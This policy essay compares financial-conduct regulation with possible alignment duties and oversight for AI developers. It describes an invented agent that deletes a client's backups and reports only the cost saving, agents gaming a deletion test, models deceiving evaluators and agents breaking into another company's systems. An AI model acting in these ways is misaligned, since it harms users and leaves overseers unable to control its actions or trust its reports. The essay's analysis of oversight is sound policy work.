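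The bank would need to keep the instructions it gave the agent and any targets it used to train or assess the agent. It could also use the agent's logs to compare how quickly the agent acts when a move costs the bank money and when it benefits the bank, which would be harder to do with human staff.

The harm was foreseeable because the customer had told the bank's system about the boiler. Before launch, the bank should have tested the agent on simulated customers with irregular incomes, large upcoming bills or signs of vulnerability. It could also have set a limit outside the model, such as a rule that £3,000 must always stay available.

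After launch, the bank would need to know how many customers went overdrawn or borrowed soon after the agent moved their money, and how that compared with similar customers who did not use the agent. It could not rely on the average gain in interest, which could hide large losses for a few people. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that smaller firms can use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm.

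For customer support, the bank should be able to show that customers can see what the agent did, stop it and reach someone with the authority to release the money. If switching the agent on takes one tap and switching it off takes a phone call, the bank has probably created an unreasonable barrier. The bank also needs a record of the customer's request, the accounts the agent considered and the version of the model it used. Asking the model for an explanation months later is a poor substitute, because the answer may not describe what led to the transfer.

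This evidence would help the FCA judge the bank, but the Duty sets no acceptable error rate. If the agent made a million transfers a year and 0.1% left customers short of cash, it would harm 1,000 people. The bank might argue that the other customers gained far more than those people lost. The FCA would have to decide whether a prudent firm would have launched the agent without the £3,000 limit. The bank would have trouble defending that choice because the limit has so little downside.

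### What the Mills Review found

The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings, panels and roundtables with firms, academics, consumer groups and regulators. It also used focus groups and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers (FCA, 2026). One in five UK adults was open to AI making financial decisions for them.

Mills concludes that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Respondents wanted the FCA to explain how the existing rules apply to AI, not to replace the framework, and no firm argued for changing how the Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility. There is reason for some caution, because Mills helped to build the Consumer Duty and firms have an interest in avoiding stricter rules. However, he identifies several places where the framework could fail.

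He describes five roles for the human, from using AI as a tool to watching it act. The table below combines his examples for savings with his ratings of three parts of the framework. The "regulatory perimeter" separates activities that need FCA authorisation from those that do not.

| Human's role | What the AI does with savings | Consumer Duty | Senior Managers Regime | Regulatory perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
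| Operator | Summarises an account's terms | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| Collaborator | Compares accounts with the customer | Effective | Effective | More complex |
| Consultant | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | Effective, with questions about fair value | Effective, but people may need to challenge the AI | Pressure emerging |
| Approver | Prepares a transfer for approval | More complex | More complex | Under pressure |
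| Observer | Moves money within agreed limits and keeps a log | Under pressure | Under pressure | May no longer fit |

The customer with the broken boiler was an observer, so she did not approve each transfer. Mills thinks a single consent may be inadequate for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, and that customers may lose money before they notice anything. If the customer had approved each transfer, the bank could have warned her about the withdrawal ban and recorded her answer. Her answer would have been better evidence of consent, although people who receive many such requests may stop reading them.

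Executives face a similar difficulty. An executive is still responsible for the agent under the regime, but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control over it. Mills warns that human reviewers can be overloaded, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. Having an employee approve transfers therefore wouldn't necessarily make the agent safer.

These ratings are mostly forecasts, since few firms have deployed agents with broad autonomy. They are plausible because the Duty relies on firms knowing what customers understood and what happened to them, which becomes harder as people make fewer of the decisions.

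Mills is most concerned about harm that no single firm can see. If many banks use the same model, one fault could affect all their customers at once, or the banks could all stop lending to the same group of borrowers. AI agents working for savers might also move money so often that banks changed their prices or products. He recommends that the FCA monitor shared models and infrastructure as well as supervising individual firms, and use AI to help find patterns across firms.

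### Suppliers outside the FCA's remit

A general-purpose chatbot can influence savers even if its developer is not subject to the Consumer Duty. According to Mills, about 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that only 40% recognise that they have no recourse after acting on such advice. In Mills's ratings, the regulatory perimeter comes under strain before the Duty does, because AI can shape people's choices without carrying out a regulated activity.

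Mills recommends that the FCA consider a review of these tools within three to six months of his report, which would mean by early January 2027. The FCA could then change its guidance, leave things as they are, or ask the government to move the perimeter, which the Treasury defines rather than the FCA. Mills also wants the authorities to consider giving the FCA and other regulators more powers to deal with harm that spreads across firms and sectors.

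The Treasury can bring a supplier under financial regulators' oversight by designating it a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. This could apply to an AI developer on which many banks depend. But the regime is designed to protect resilience, so it would not obviously cover a model that was always available but consistently gave savers bad recommendations.

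The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the regulatory perimeter might eventually have to change, but that this was a question for society and Parliament. For now, he wanted to make full use of existing powers, Legal 500 reports. The FCA has asked AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models give. A bank under the Duty would have to test, where appropriate, whether its customers understood such a disclaimer, but the FCA can only ask a developer outside its remit to do the same.

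A company whose AI agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice may need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology company. The FCA says it will intervene if a company offers regulated services without authorisation. It published this warning on the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*. Meta says Muse can renew car insurance, among other tasks. The FCA did not name any company, and Meta said it had engaged constructively with regulators.

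### AI testing and the promised guide

The FCA runs an AI Lab where firms can try out AI systems with its help. The Lab includes the Supercharged Sandbox, which the chipmaker NVIDIA supports, and AI Live Testing, in which the FCA works directly with small groups of firms. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each. It began work with the first in October 2025 and promised an evaluation report after about 12 months. Applications to the Lab and the sandbox have since risen by around 50% in a year, and several are for trials of payments by AI agents.

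A rise in applications shows that firms want the FCA's help, but not that testing makes their systems safer. Firms that volunteer to show a regulator their AI are likely to be more careful than average. The evaluation report will be more useful if it describes systems that failed or that firms changed because of the tests.

The FCA published the guide it had promised, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It draws on the programmes' tests, ordinary supervision and discussions with industry. It contains 20 short case studies covering the Consumer Duty, governance and operational resilience, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The guide creates no new requirements, and the FCA intends to update it as the technology changes.

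In one example of good practice, a firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Testing the replies was better than assuming they were clear, as some firms did. But consumers can find a letter clear and still misunderstand it, much as customers could be satisfied with PPI they could never claim on. The firm could have learned more by asking consumers what they would do after reading the letter.

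Another firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to identify customers who might need help from a person. As Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains, the FCA criticises firms that rely too heavily on untested language models to spot such signs. It also criticises firms that exaggerate how accurate their systems are. It accepts that a firm may be unable to explain a complex model in technical detail, but customers should know when the firm is using AI, what the system's limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong.

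The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who could challenge it, and their staff had no clear way to escalate problems. One firm, by contrast, had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses. The FCA also expects firms to have a fallback if a model fails, and to report serious AI failures and near-misses. Reports of near-misses could be particularly valuable, because several banks might notice the same fault before it cost customers much money.

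The examples help a firm decide what to test and whom to put in charge, but they don't specify how many harmful transfers would be too many for the bank in the savings case. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA has also called for clear limits on agents. The bank could apply that advice directly by capping transfers or reserving cash for emergencies.

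### The critics and "reasonable steps"

Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that the Mills Review followed criticism of regulators by MPs. The Treasury Committee had held an inquiry into AI in financial services, and in March 2026 the FCA responded to one of the committee's recommendations by agreeing to publish examples of good and poor practice. The guide therefore resulted partly from parliamentary pressure and partly from the FCA's own plans.

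Critics have a good argument that existing rules are of limited use if firms can't tell what they require of a new technology. Participants in an FCA event on AI had already asked for more clarity before live testing began, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. TheCityUK, a financial industry body, asks in its submission *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* how the Duty and the rules for senior managers apply when a firm depends on a complex chain of suppliers. Its members disagreed about the remedy, with some wanting non-binding examples and others thinking the FCA should clarify only problems it had evidence of.

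The phrase "reasonable steps" is especially important to executives because their careers depend on it. Suppose the executive responsible for the savings agent read the supplier's test results, approved a limit on transfers and received a monthly report. If the agent still harmed 1,000 customers, she would want to know whether she should have commissioned independent tests. The FCA sensibly tells senior managers to seek appropriate information and expertise and to avoid treating human oversight as a box-ticking exercise, but she could not tell from this advice whether the tests were necessary.

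Mills thinks clearer guidance on reasonable steps would give firms more confidence to adopt autonomous AI. But if that guidance were a fixed list, executives might complete it and stop looking for problems. The FCA could instead require a minimum set of evidence, such as the firm's own tests, a usable log and regular figures on harm. This could reduce the uncertainty without defining every adequate precaution. The Duty's value assessments already work this way, but their weaknesses in the savings market suggest that supervisors would also have to check the quality of the AI evidence.

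The survey by the Bank of England and the FCA suggests that monitoring should be a priority, because firms more often had pre-deployment controls on data risks than ongoing monitoring and review. A model's performance can deteriorate as customers and products change, so a good test result at launch may be little evidence of how well the model works a year later.

### A bank's duty and a developer's duty

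The Consumer Duty makes a bank responsible for what happens to its customers when it uses AI. A duty on the developer would concern how the model behaves wherever people use it. Either party could meet its duty while the other breaches its own.

Suppose the model behind the savings agent tends to ignore plans that customers describe as uncertain, such as possibly replacing a boiler. A bank could deal with this by reserving £3,000 in every easy-access account, and might then comply with the Duty. The model would still have the fault, and could make the same mistake when another company used it to book medical appointments. In a different case, a bank might tell a model to keep savers in low-interest accounts, and the model might follow its instructions perfectly. The bank would be at fault, although the developer might also be expected to build a model that refused to deceive customers for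 a bank.

Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November 2026 that the risk of "principal-agent misalignment", in which an agent does not act as the person it works for would want, was not new. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and did not call for new regulations. A bank can retrain or dismiss a careless adviser. It can also restrict or replace an AI model, but it usually can't retrain one that belongs to someone else, and changing supplier won't help much if the alternatives have the same fault.

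The bank may also know little about how the developer trained the model or what an update changed. In the survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material. For such systems, 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A large bank may be able to negotiate advance notice of updates and access to test results, but a small one may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

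## An AI alignment duty filled by technical standards or by a supervisor

A legal duty on the developer could cover faults in a model that a bank can neither see nor repair. Suppose the duty read: "A developer must ensure that its model acts within the intentions of those it serves." No jurisdiction appears to have enacted such a duty. The closest law is probably the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). The Act's preamble mentions alignment with human intent when it describes those risks. But the preamble is not binding, and a model can depart from its user's intentions without creating a systemic risk.

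An invented case shows how much the sentence leaves open. The owner of a small design studio asks an AI agent to halve her cloud storage bill. The agent finds that most of the bill pays for backups, deletes them, and reports that the bill has fallen by 60%. It has followed her instruction, but she would not have let it delete the backups if it had asked.

The word "intentions" covers this much better than "instructions". It works less well if she had once told the agent her old projects were worthless. "Those it serves" is also unclear, because some of the deleted files belonged to her clients, who never used the agent.

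### What a standards committee would write

In the European system, the Commission would ask the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, for a specification. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, would draft it. National standards bodies and other interested groups could comment during the enquiry stage.

People from outside industry can help draft the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to JTC 21's first standard for the Act from the beginning. But the Commission received questions about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman followed. The drafting process matters for alignment because a committee that decided whether the studio's clients count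 would be settling a political question in technical language.

The committee would then have to replace "intentions" with things a tester can measure. The requirements below are invented examples of what engineers could write today.

| Part of the duty | Possible requirement | What a model could still do after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within what the user wanted | The agent takes no destructive action without asking in 1,000 simulated tasks that offer a tempting shortcut | Delete backups in a situation unlike any of the tasks |
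| Honest reporting | The agent's account of its work matches the log in at least 99% of tasks | Omit a consequence that the log does not record |
| Human control | The agent stops within one second of a stop command | Finish the damage before anyone notices |
| Record-keeping | The developer keeps a log of every action for six months | Behave badly and leave a complete record of it |

The first requirement would probably have caught the agent that deleted the backups, but it is less strict than it looks. If an agent passes all of 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.3% (roughly three divided by the number of tests). If users gave it a million such tasks a day, as many as 3,000 destructive actions a day would still be consistent with that result. The agent would have to pass about three million tests without a failure to show, with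 the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

A large developer might manage this with simulated tasks, which take few resources to run. But the calculation holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way in both. Schuett and colleagues worry that future systems could deceive their operators, which would make the systems' safety extremely hard to evaluate. They also thought in 2024 that the field was still far from a rigorous science of evaluation.

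A standard can set a goal and leave the method to the developer. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies take this approach to preventing misuse, where the goal might be a level of resistance to attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Europe's draft cybersecurity standard for AI, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), similarly offers objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. This approach should help a standard stay useful when techniques change, but deciding what is adequate requires some of the judgement that the standard was supposed to remove.

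### What a pass would prove

The presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard extends only to the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission states in its formal request for standards under the AI Act. The Commission also reviews the content of each standard before publishing the reference that brings the presumption into effect, according to its *General FAQ*. If an alignment duty worked the same way, a developer that passed all the tests in the table would start from a strong legal position, and a regulator who thought the model was misaligned would have to explain what the tests had missed.

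EN 18286, the first European standard under the Act, concerns management more than models. It specifies how an organisation that provides AI systems should define, implement and maintain a quality management system, meaning the procedures it uses to control its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) states that "This standard changes everything," which is a strong claim for a document about procedures. Good procedures help, and an auditor can check them. But passing such an audit would prove about as much as passing the FSA's March 2007 test of Treating Customers Fairly, which firms could pass by having plans and people in charge.

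A behavioural standard would give the public more information than a supervisor would. The studio owner could compare two agents' test results before giving either one access to her files, whereas a supervisor's discussions with a developer are mostly private. The pass mark would also be the same whether or not ministers like the company.

### How long European standards have taken

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI, to be delivered by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became usable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The first presumption of compliance therefore came 41 months after the request.

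Other important standards are still drafts. JTC 21 had published 18 standards and was developing 35, according to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, but the published ones include technical reports and a document on the competence of professional AI ethicists. As of October 2026, only EN 18286 gave a presumption of compliance with the Act.

| Standard | Subject | Progress | Listed publication date |
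|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Usable as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 | Already published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 | Not given |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness, including logging | Draft sent for enquiry on 28 May 2026, against a due date of 12 February 2025 | 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent for enquiry on 7 May 2026, against a due date of 27 August 2025 | 12 January 2027 |

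Details of the drafts come from the catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and the cybersecurity standard. The listed dates could easily slip again. A published standard must also pass the Commission's review. For EN 18286, that review came roughly three months after adoption.

Late standards are one reason the EU has postponed parts of the AI Act. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved amendments to the Act (Council of the EU, 2026). The rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply on 2 August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) attributes part of the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to late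 standards, but also cites member states' delays in setting up authorities and systems for assessing products.

None of these standards is for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. If the Commission asked for an alignment standard in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first presumption of conformity would arrive in June 2030. JTC 21 might be faster the second time, since it is already set up and has experience, but measuring whether a model respects people's intentions is surely harder than describing a quality management system.

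Revision would be slow too. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that they could skip the formal vote that normally follows an enquiry if the enquiry's result was positive. They would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. It gets a first edition out sooner, but somebody may already have raised a good objection to the standard by the time it is published.

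Suppose agents learned to pass the deletion test by moving backups to a folder that the storage company empties every night. A committee would have to draft, consult on and publish an amendment, and the Commission would have to review it. Until then, developers could rely on the old edition. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting a regulator suspend the presumption as soon as a serious gap appeared, but developers would then lose some of the certainty they were promised.

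### What a supervisor would do with the same duty

A supervisor could begin with the sentence itself and put a few outcomes under it, as the FCA did with the Consumer Duty. For example:

1. Models ask before they take a step that is hard to reverse, unless the user has clearly authorised it.
2. Models give an honest account of what they did, including what went wrong.
3. Users can see what a model is doing, stop it, and undo its work where that is possible.
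4. Developers look for cases in which their models departed from people's intentions, and correct the cause.

The supervisor would then publish examples. An example of good practice might describe a developer that, with its users' permission, samples tasks in which its agent deleted something and asks those users whether they would have approved the deletion beforehand. If many would not have, the developer changes the agent's training or withholds the agent's permission to delete until it has found the cause.

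The matching example of poor practice might describe a developer that monitors the same agent by counting how many users press a "thumbs up" button. The studio owner would press it, because her bill has fallen and she doesn't yet know that her backups are gone. Insurers under Treating Customers Fairly made the same mistake with satisfaction surveys. Developers can learn from the two examples that they have to find out what users would have wanted if they had known the facts, which is not obvious from the duty alone.

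Most developers would infer a general point like this from the examples without help. But they still wouldn't know how many unwanted deletions are too many, and in the first year the supervisor might not know either.

Inspectors would start with records that a standards tester might never see: logs of failed tasks, user complaints, the targets the developer used in training, and the tests it ran before release, including any it abandoned after bad results. They could interview staff who had argued against a release. They could also run their own tests on tasks the developer had not seen, which would make it harder to train a model just to pass the tests.

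The developer might also have to submit a safety case, which Schuett and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. For the storage agent, the developer might claim that it rarely deletes anything the user would want to keep, cite the tests and user interviews that support the claim, and explain what would limit the damage if the claim were wrong. Unlike a pass mark, a safety case gives an inspector reasoning to challenge, and the inspector can focus on its weakest point.

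To have any effect, the supervisor would need powers to give orders. It could order the developer to:

- remove the agent's power to delete files without approval
- pay for a report by an independent expert, as financial regulators can
- delay a release, or withdraw a model already in use
- warn affected users and help them recover what they lost.

These orders could follow within days of the first reports about lost backups, long before a committee could meet, but only if the supervisor had staff who understood the logs. A weak supervisor with a broad duty might be worse than a mediocre technical standard, because the standard would at least catch the failures known when it was written. Inspectors who see the same few companies every week may also come to share the companies' view of what is reasonable, and outsiders would have no test results to check that view against.

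### The EU code of practice as a middle form

The AI Act has no standards for general-purpose models yet, so the Commission points developers to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories with the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, assess named risks, including the loss of human control over a model, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to explain them to officials, who can disagree.

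The code is therefore much more specific than a principle, but it doesn't give outsiders a pass mark to check a model against. It sets out what work the developer should do and leaves them to choose most of the difficult numbers. The Consumer Duty's rules on value assessments are similar, because they strictly require an assessment without clearly defining the right price.

The Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, comparable to harmonised standards. But the European Parliament points out that signing it does not give a company the presumption of compliance. A signatory gets less legal protection than a firm that followed the FSA's confirmed industry guidance, which gave the firm a defence against enforcement. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

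The code would do little for the studio owner. Its safety commitments concern systemic risks, and one small company's lost backups hardly qualify, even if the same fault in the agent would matter a great deal elsewhere. An alignment code would have to cover ordinary failures as well, but it could use the same method. It could require every developer to measure the rate of unwanted destructive actions and publish the result, without yet setting a legal maximum. After two or three years, regulators would have data for choosing one.

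Under this method, developers could do all the required work and use it to defend whatever they were planning to release. The same weakness has already appeared in the savings market. Somebody at the regulator would have to read the reports critically and be prepared to reject one.

### When detailed rules are worth writing

The choice between the two approaches is partly about cost. The American legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked whether it is cheaper to decide what a law requires before people act or afterwards. (By "standards" he means principles.) Either way, somebody has to work out what careful behaviour is. The author of a detailed rule does this once, at considerable expense, and the rule is then cheap to apply. Everyone who applies a principle has to do some of that work again.

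A short formula gives the number of cases at which the two cost the same:

**Break-even number of cases = (R − S) ÷ (s − r)**

R is the cost of writing the detailed rule, and r is the cost of applying it to a single case. S and s are the corresponding costs for the principle. A case is one decision about whether some conduct complies, and its cost includes lawyers, evidence and staff time for the developer and the regulator together.

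Suppose, using invented figures, that R is £10 million, S £2 million, s £45,000 and r £5,000. The rule costs £8 million more to write but saves £40,000 per case, so it breaks even at 200 cases.

| Number of cases | Total cost with the rule | Total cost with the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £10.1 million | £2.9 million |
| 200 | £11 million | £11 million |
| 2,000 | £20 million | £92 million |

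There are only a handful of frontier developers. If five of them each made four major releases a year, there would be 20 cases a year. The rule would then save £800,000 a year and take ten years to pay for itself, but no rule about AI agents will go ten years without revision. If keeping the rule current costs at least £800,000 a year more than updating guidance under the principle, the rule will never pay for itself.

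The strength of this argument for supervision depends heavily on what counts as a case. Thousands of businesses might build products on the same few models, and each would have to decide whether its own product respected users' intentions. At that scale the detailed rule would be clearly better. The same calculation can therefore support a principle for the companies that train the models and technical standards for the many that build on them.

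The cases must also be similar. If each new model raises new questions, a rule written for the previous one will be expensive to apply or will give the wrong answer. Rules can catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, a problem that Kaplow also discusses. If the rule's mistakes cost society over £40,000 more per case than the principle's, the saving disappears, however many cases there are. With systems that could do large-scale damage, a single missed case might cost more than everything else in the calculation.

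But developers are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow counts this in favour of rules, because a vague law whose content is decided only after people act may not influence what they do. A developer that can't tell whether the supervisor will object to its storage agent may release it and find out afterwards. Published examples reduce this problem. They also save work in later cases, since nobody has to decide again whether thumbs-up ratings are good enough evidence.

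Kaplow treats how detailed a law is and when its content is decided as separate questions. A rule that agents must always ask before permanently deleting a file would have settled the studio's case in advance. It would cost far less than £10 million to write, because most of that sum would go on working out which deletions matter. But it would also make agents ask about temporary files that no one wants, until users stopped reading the requests.

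### Principles first, with rules to follow

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and moving gradually towards rules. Their suggested principles cover safety in general, so they are broader than an alignment duty. One would require developers to reduce risks from frontier systems "to an acceptable level".

They also recommend that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, which would require access to information and wide discretion to correct bad practice. They suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They also want governments to urgently build up regulators' expertise, so that regulators can eventually judge a safety case without outside help. Without close monitoring and expert regulators, the proposal would amount to little more than trusting the companies.

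The proposal leaves room for some specific rules now. Schuett and colleagues examine nine safety practices and conclude that the right level of detail differs among them. In their view, a regulator could already specify what information developers must report about their models, and requirements to give outside researchers access could also be fairly specific. They would word the rules on preventing misuse, checking training data and prioritizing safety research more abstractly, because the best methods are uncertain or likely to change.

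They would apply the same restraint to voluntary technical standards, since a detailed standard can entrench a bad method even if no law requires it. Their position differs somewhat from the European approach to high-risk systems, though less than it seems. They want close oversight only for frontier developers and a lighter regime for the great majority of AI systems, whose risks are smaller and better understood, and JTC 21 is writing standards mostly for those systems.

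For the storage agent, the regulator might begin with a principle, the four outcomes, and a requirement that developers report destructive actions. Inspectors would compare the developers' figures and learn which designs caused the fewest unwanted deletions. Once several developers had used the better design successfully, the regulator could require it or ask a standards body to specify a test for it. The standards body would then be working from a design that had succeeded in practice, which ought to be quicker and safer than guessing.

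The main difficulty is that the duty would come before the capacity to supervise it. A legislature can pass a principle in a day, but a regulator may need years to recruit people who can question a frontier developer's engineers, and those companies pay far higher salaries. In the meantime, a broad duty would have little oversight, much as when most firms ignored Treating Customers Fairly until fines and deadlines arrived. The paper's own comparison with American nuclear power shows that this order is not inevitable, since that regime began with concrete rules from the regulator's own experts and moved towards principles later.

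Schuett and colleagues accept that rules might be better from the start if good safety measures already existed and officials could describe them, if people outside the companies could innovate just as well, and if legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024 they did not think these conditions held overall. Their case also depends on several assumptions about developers and regulators, including that frontier companies can cope with legal uncertainty. But they do not say how much evidence or expertise would justify moving from principles to rules. To address this, a law could require the regulator to review each outcome every two years and either propose a rule or explain why it is too early for one.

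### Supervising the company and auditing its promises

A standard normally applies to a product, and so do many proposals for AI regulation. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating frontier developers as entities. They would select companies by a feature such as their spending on AI research, instead of by the computing power that went into a particular model.

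This is close to how the FCA supervises a bank, whatever products the bank sells. The approach suits an alignment duty because some of the most important decisions are not tied to any one product. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, use it to help train the next model, or decide not to investigate a certain kind of complaint. A test at the point of sale would come too late for the first two and would not reveal the third.

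Entity-based supervision determines which companies the regulator watches, but it still needs a duty that specifies what those companies must achieve. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a capable model, so the regulator would need some power to add companies below the threshold.

American states have relied more on developers' promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Each developer chooses much of what its framework contains, so the Act does not impose an alignment duty.

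Such a law is stronger if an independent party checks that the developer did what it promised. Schuett and colleagues recommend "governance audits" for this, alongside outside tests for dangerous capabilities. An auditor might find, for example, that a developer had promised to test every agent on deletion tasks but skipped the tests for one release because it was late. That finding would be hard to dispute, and the auditor would not need an opinion on what alignment means.

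Such an audit can only check whether the developer kept its own promise. If the developer had promised only to collect thumbs-up ratings, and had done so carefully, the auditor would have to report full compliance even though the studio owner's backups were still missing. To find the developer at fault, the auditor would need either a technical standard that required better evidence or a supervisor with the authority to call the promise inadequate.

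## Where the financial precedent fits AI developers and where it does not

British financial regulators worked out what "fairly" and "good outcomes" meant in an industry where they licensed the firms and understood the products, and where customers could complain. A supervisor of frontier AI developers starting in late 2026 would lack most of these advantages, although it would have far fewer companies to watch.

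Schuett and colleagues base their advice to start with principles on seven assumptions, and they accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. The table below compares retail finance with frontier AI on each assumption. The entries are rough judgements, and those for finance draw on the history of Treating Customers Fairly (TCF) and the Consumer Duty.

| Assumption | Retail finance | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
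|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly false, since mis-selling and overcharging are old problems | True |
| Many safety practices are immature | Mostly false | True, though practices are improving |
| Companies are best placed to improve those practices | Partly true, but firms often measured the wrong things | Mostly true |
| Companies' incentives differ from the public interest | True | True |
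| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Partly true, but the FCA can demand data from a whole market | True |
| Regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules | True for savings accounts, doubtful for GAP insurance | Plausible but untested |
| Companies can cope with legal uncertainty | True for large banks, less so for small brokers | True for the largest developers |

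### What the assumptions support

Poorly understood risks and immature practices are a stronger argument for principles in AI than in finance. Financial regulators could recognise a mis-sold insurance policy long before they wrote the Consumer Duty. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and alignment requirements after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Much of a detailed rulebook finished that June would probably have needed revising by the autumn.

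Developers have the best resources for inventing safety methods. They employ many of the leading researchers, pay them more than other institutions can, and can give them unrestricted access to models. But they may not be the best judges of whether their methods work. Insurers knew their products better than the FSA did, and still relied on satisfaction surveys to assess their results. Developers' advantages are therefore a good reason to let them choose their methods, but not to let them choose how the results are assessed.

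Schuett and colleagues expect competition to push developers to spend too little on safety, but they are unsure which kind of regulation this favours. Companies with bad incentives might abuse the freedom that principles give them, or they might follow detailed rules to the letter and defeat their purpose. Developers already face this pressure. OpenAI has complained about the competitive cost of pausing work on its most capable models. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sold shares to the public in November after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. The case of payment protection insurance (PPI) suggests that close supervision matters more than how the regulation is worded, since firms sold PPI for years under both principles and detailed rules.

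Two of the assumptions are in tension, because a regulator with little expertise must judge experts' work well. Schuett and colleagues reply that judging a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask independent specialists for help. This is often true, since an inspector can see that thumbs-up ratings are poor evidence of alignment without knowing how to train an agent. But the worst flaw in a developer's argument may be a risk it leaves out, and a reviewer might need almost as much knowledge as the developer to notice.

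Frontier developers can afford lawyers, so legal uncertainty is unlikely to ruin them. But most of the large firms Gilad studied coped easily with an uncertain duty by assuming that it required little of them.

### What a supervisor could measure

The FCA could tell that GAP insurance was poor value because insurers paid out only 6% of premiums in claims. It can also compare banks' interest rates and count complaints. Alignment has no equivalent to these measures, which are imperfect but roughly comparable across firms.

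Developers have begun to look for a common measure, though mainly of capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before building systems that crossed each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4.

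InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories cannot easily compare these figures. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. For example, if one model divides a passage into 25 pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of one in four, and another divides it into 50 pieces and gives each a probability of one in two, both assign the same probability to the whole passage. Yet the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2.

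Researchers can correct perplexity for the length of the pieces of text, but it also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures either, because they come from its internal code. Even with a perfect version of the measure, a supervisor could not tell whether an agent was likely to delete somebody's backups. OpenAI's suggested test for the first threshold is more relevant because it checks whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. Monitoring is easier, for example, when a model that intends to cheat writes so before acting.

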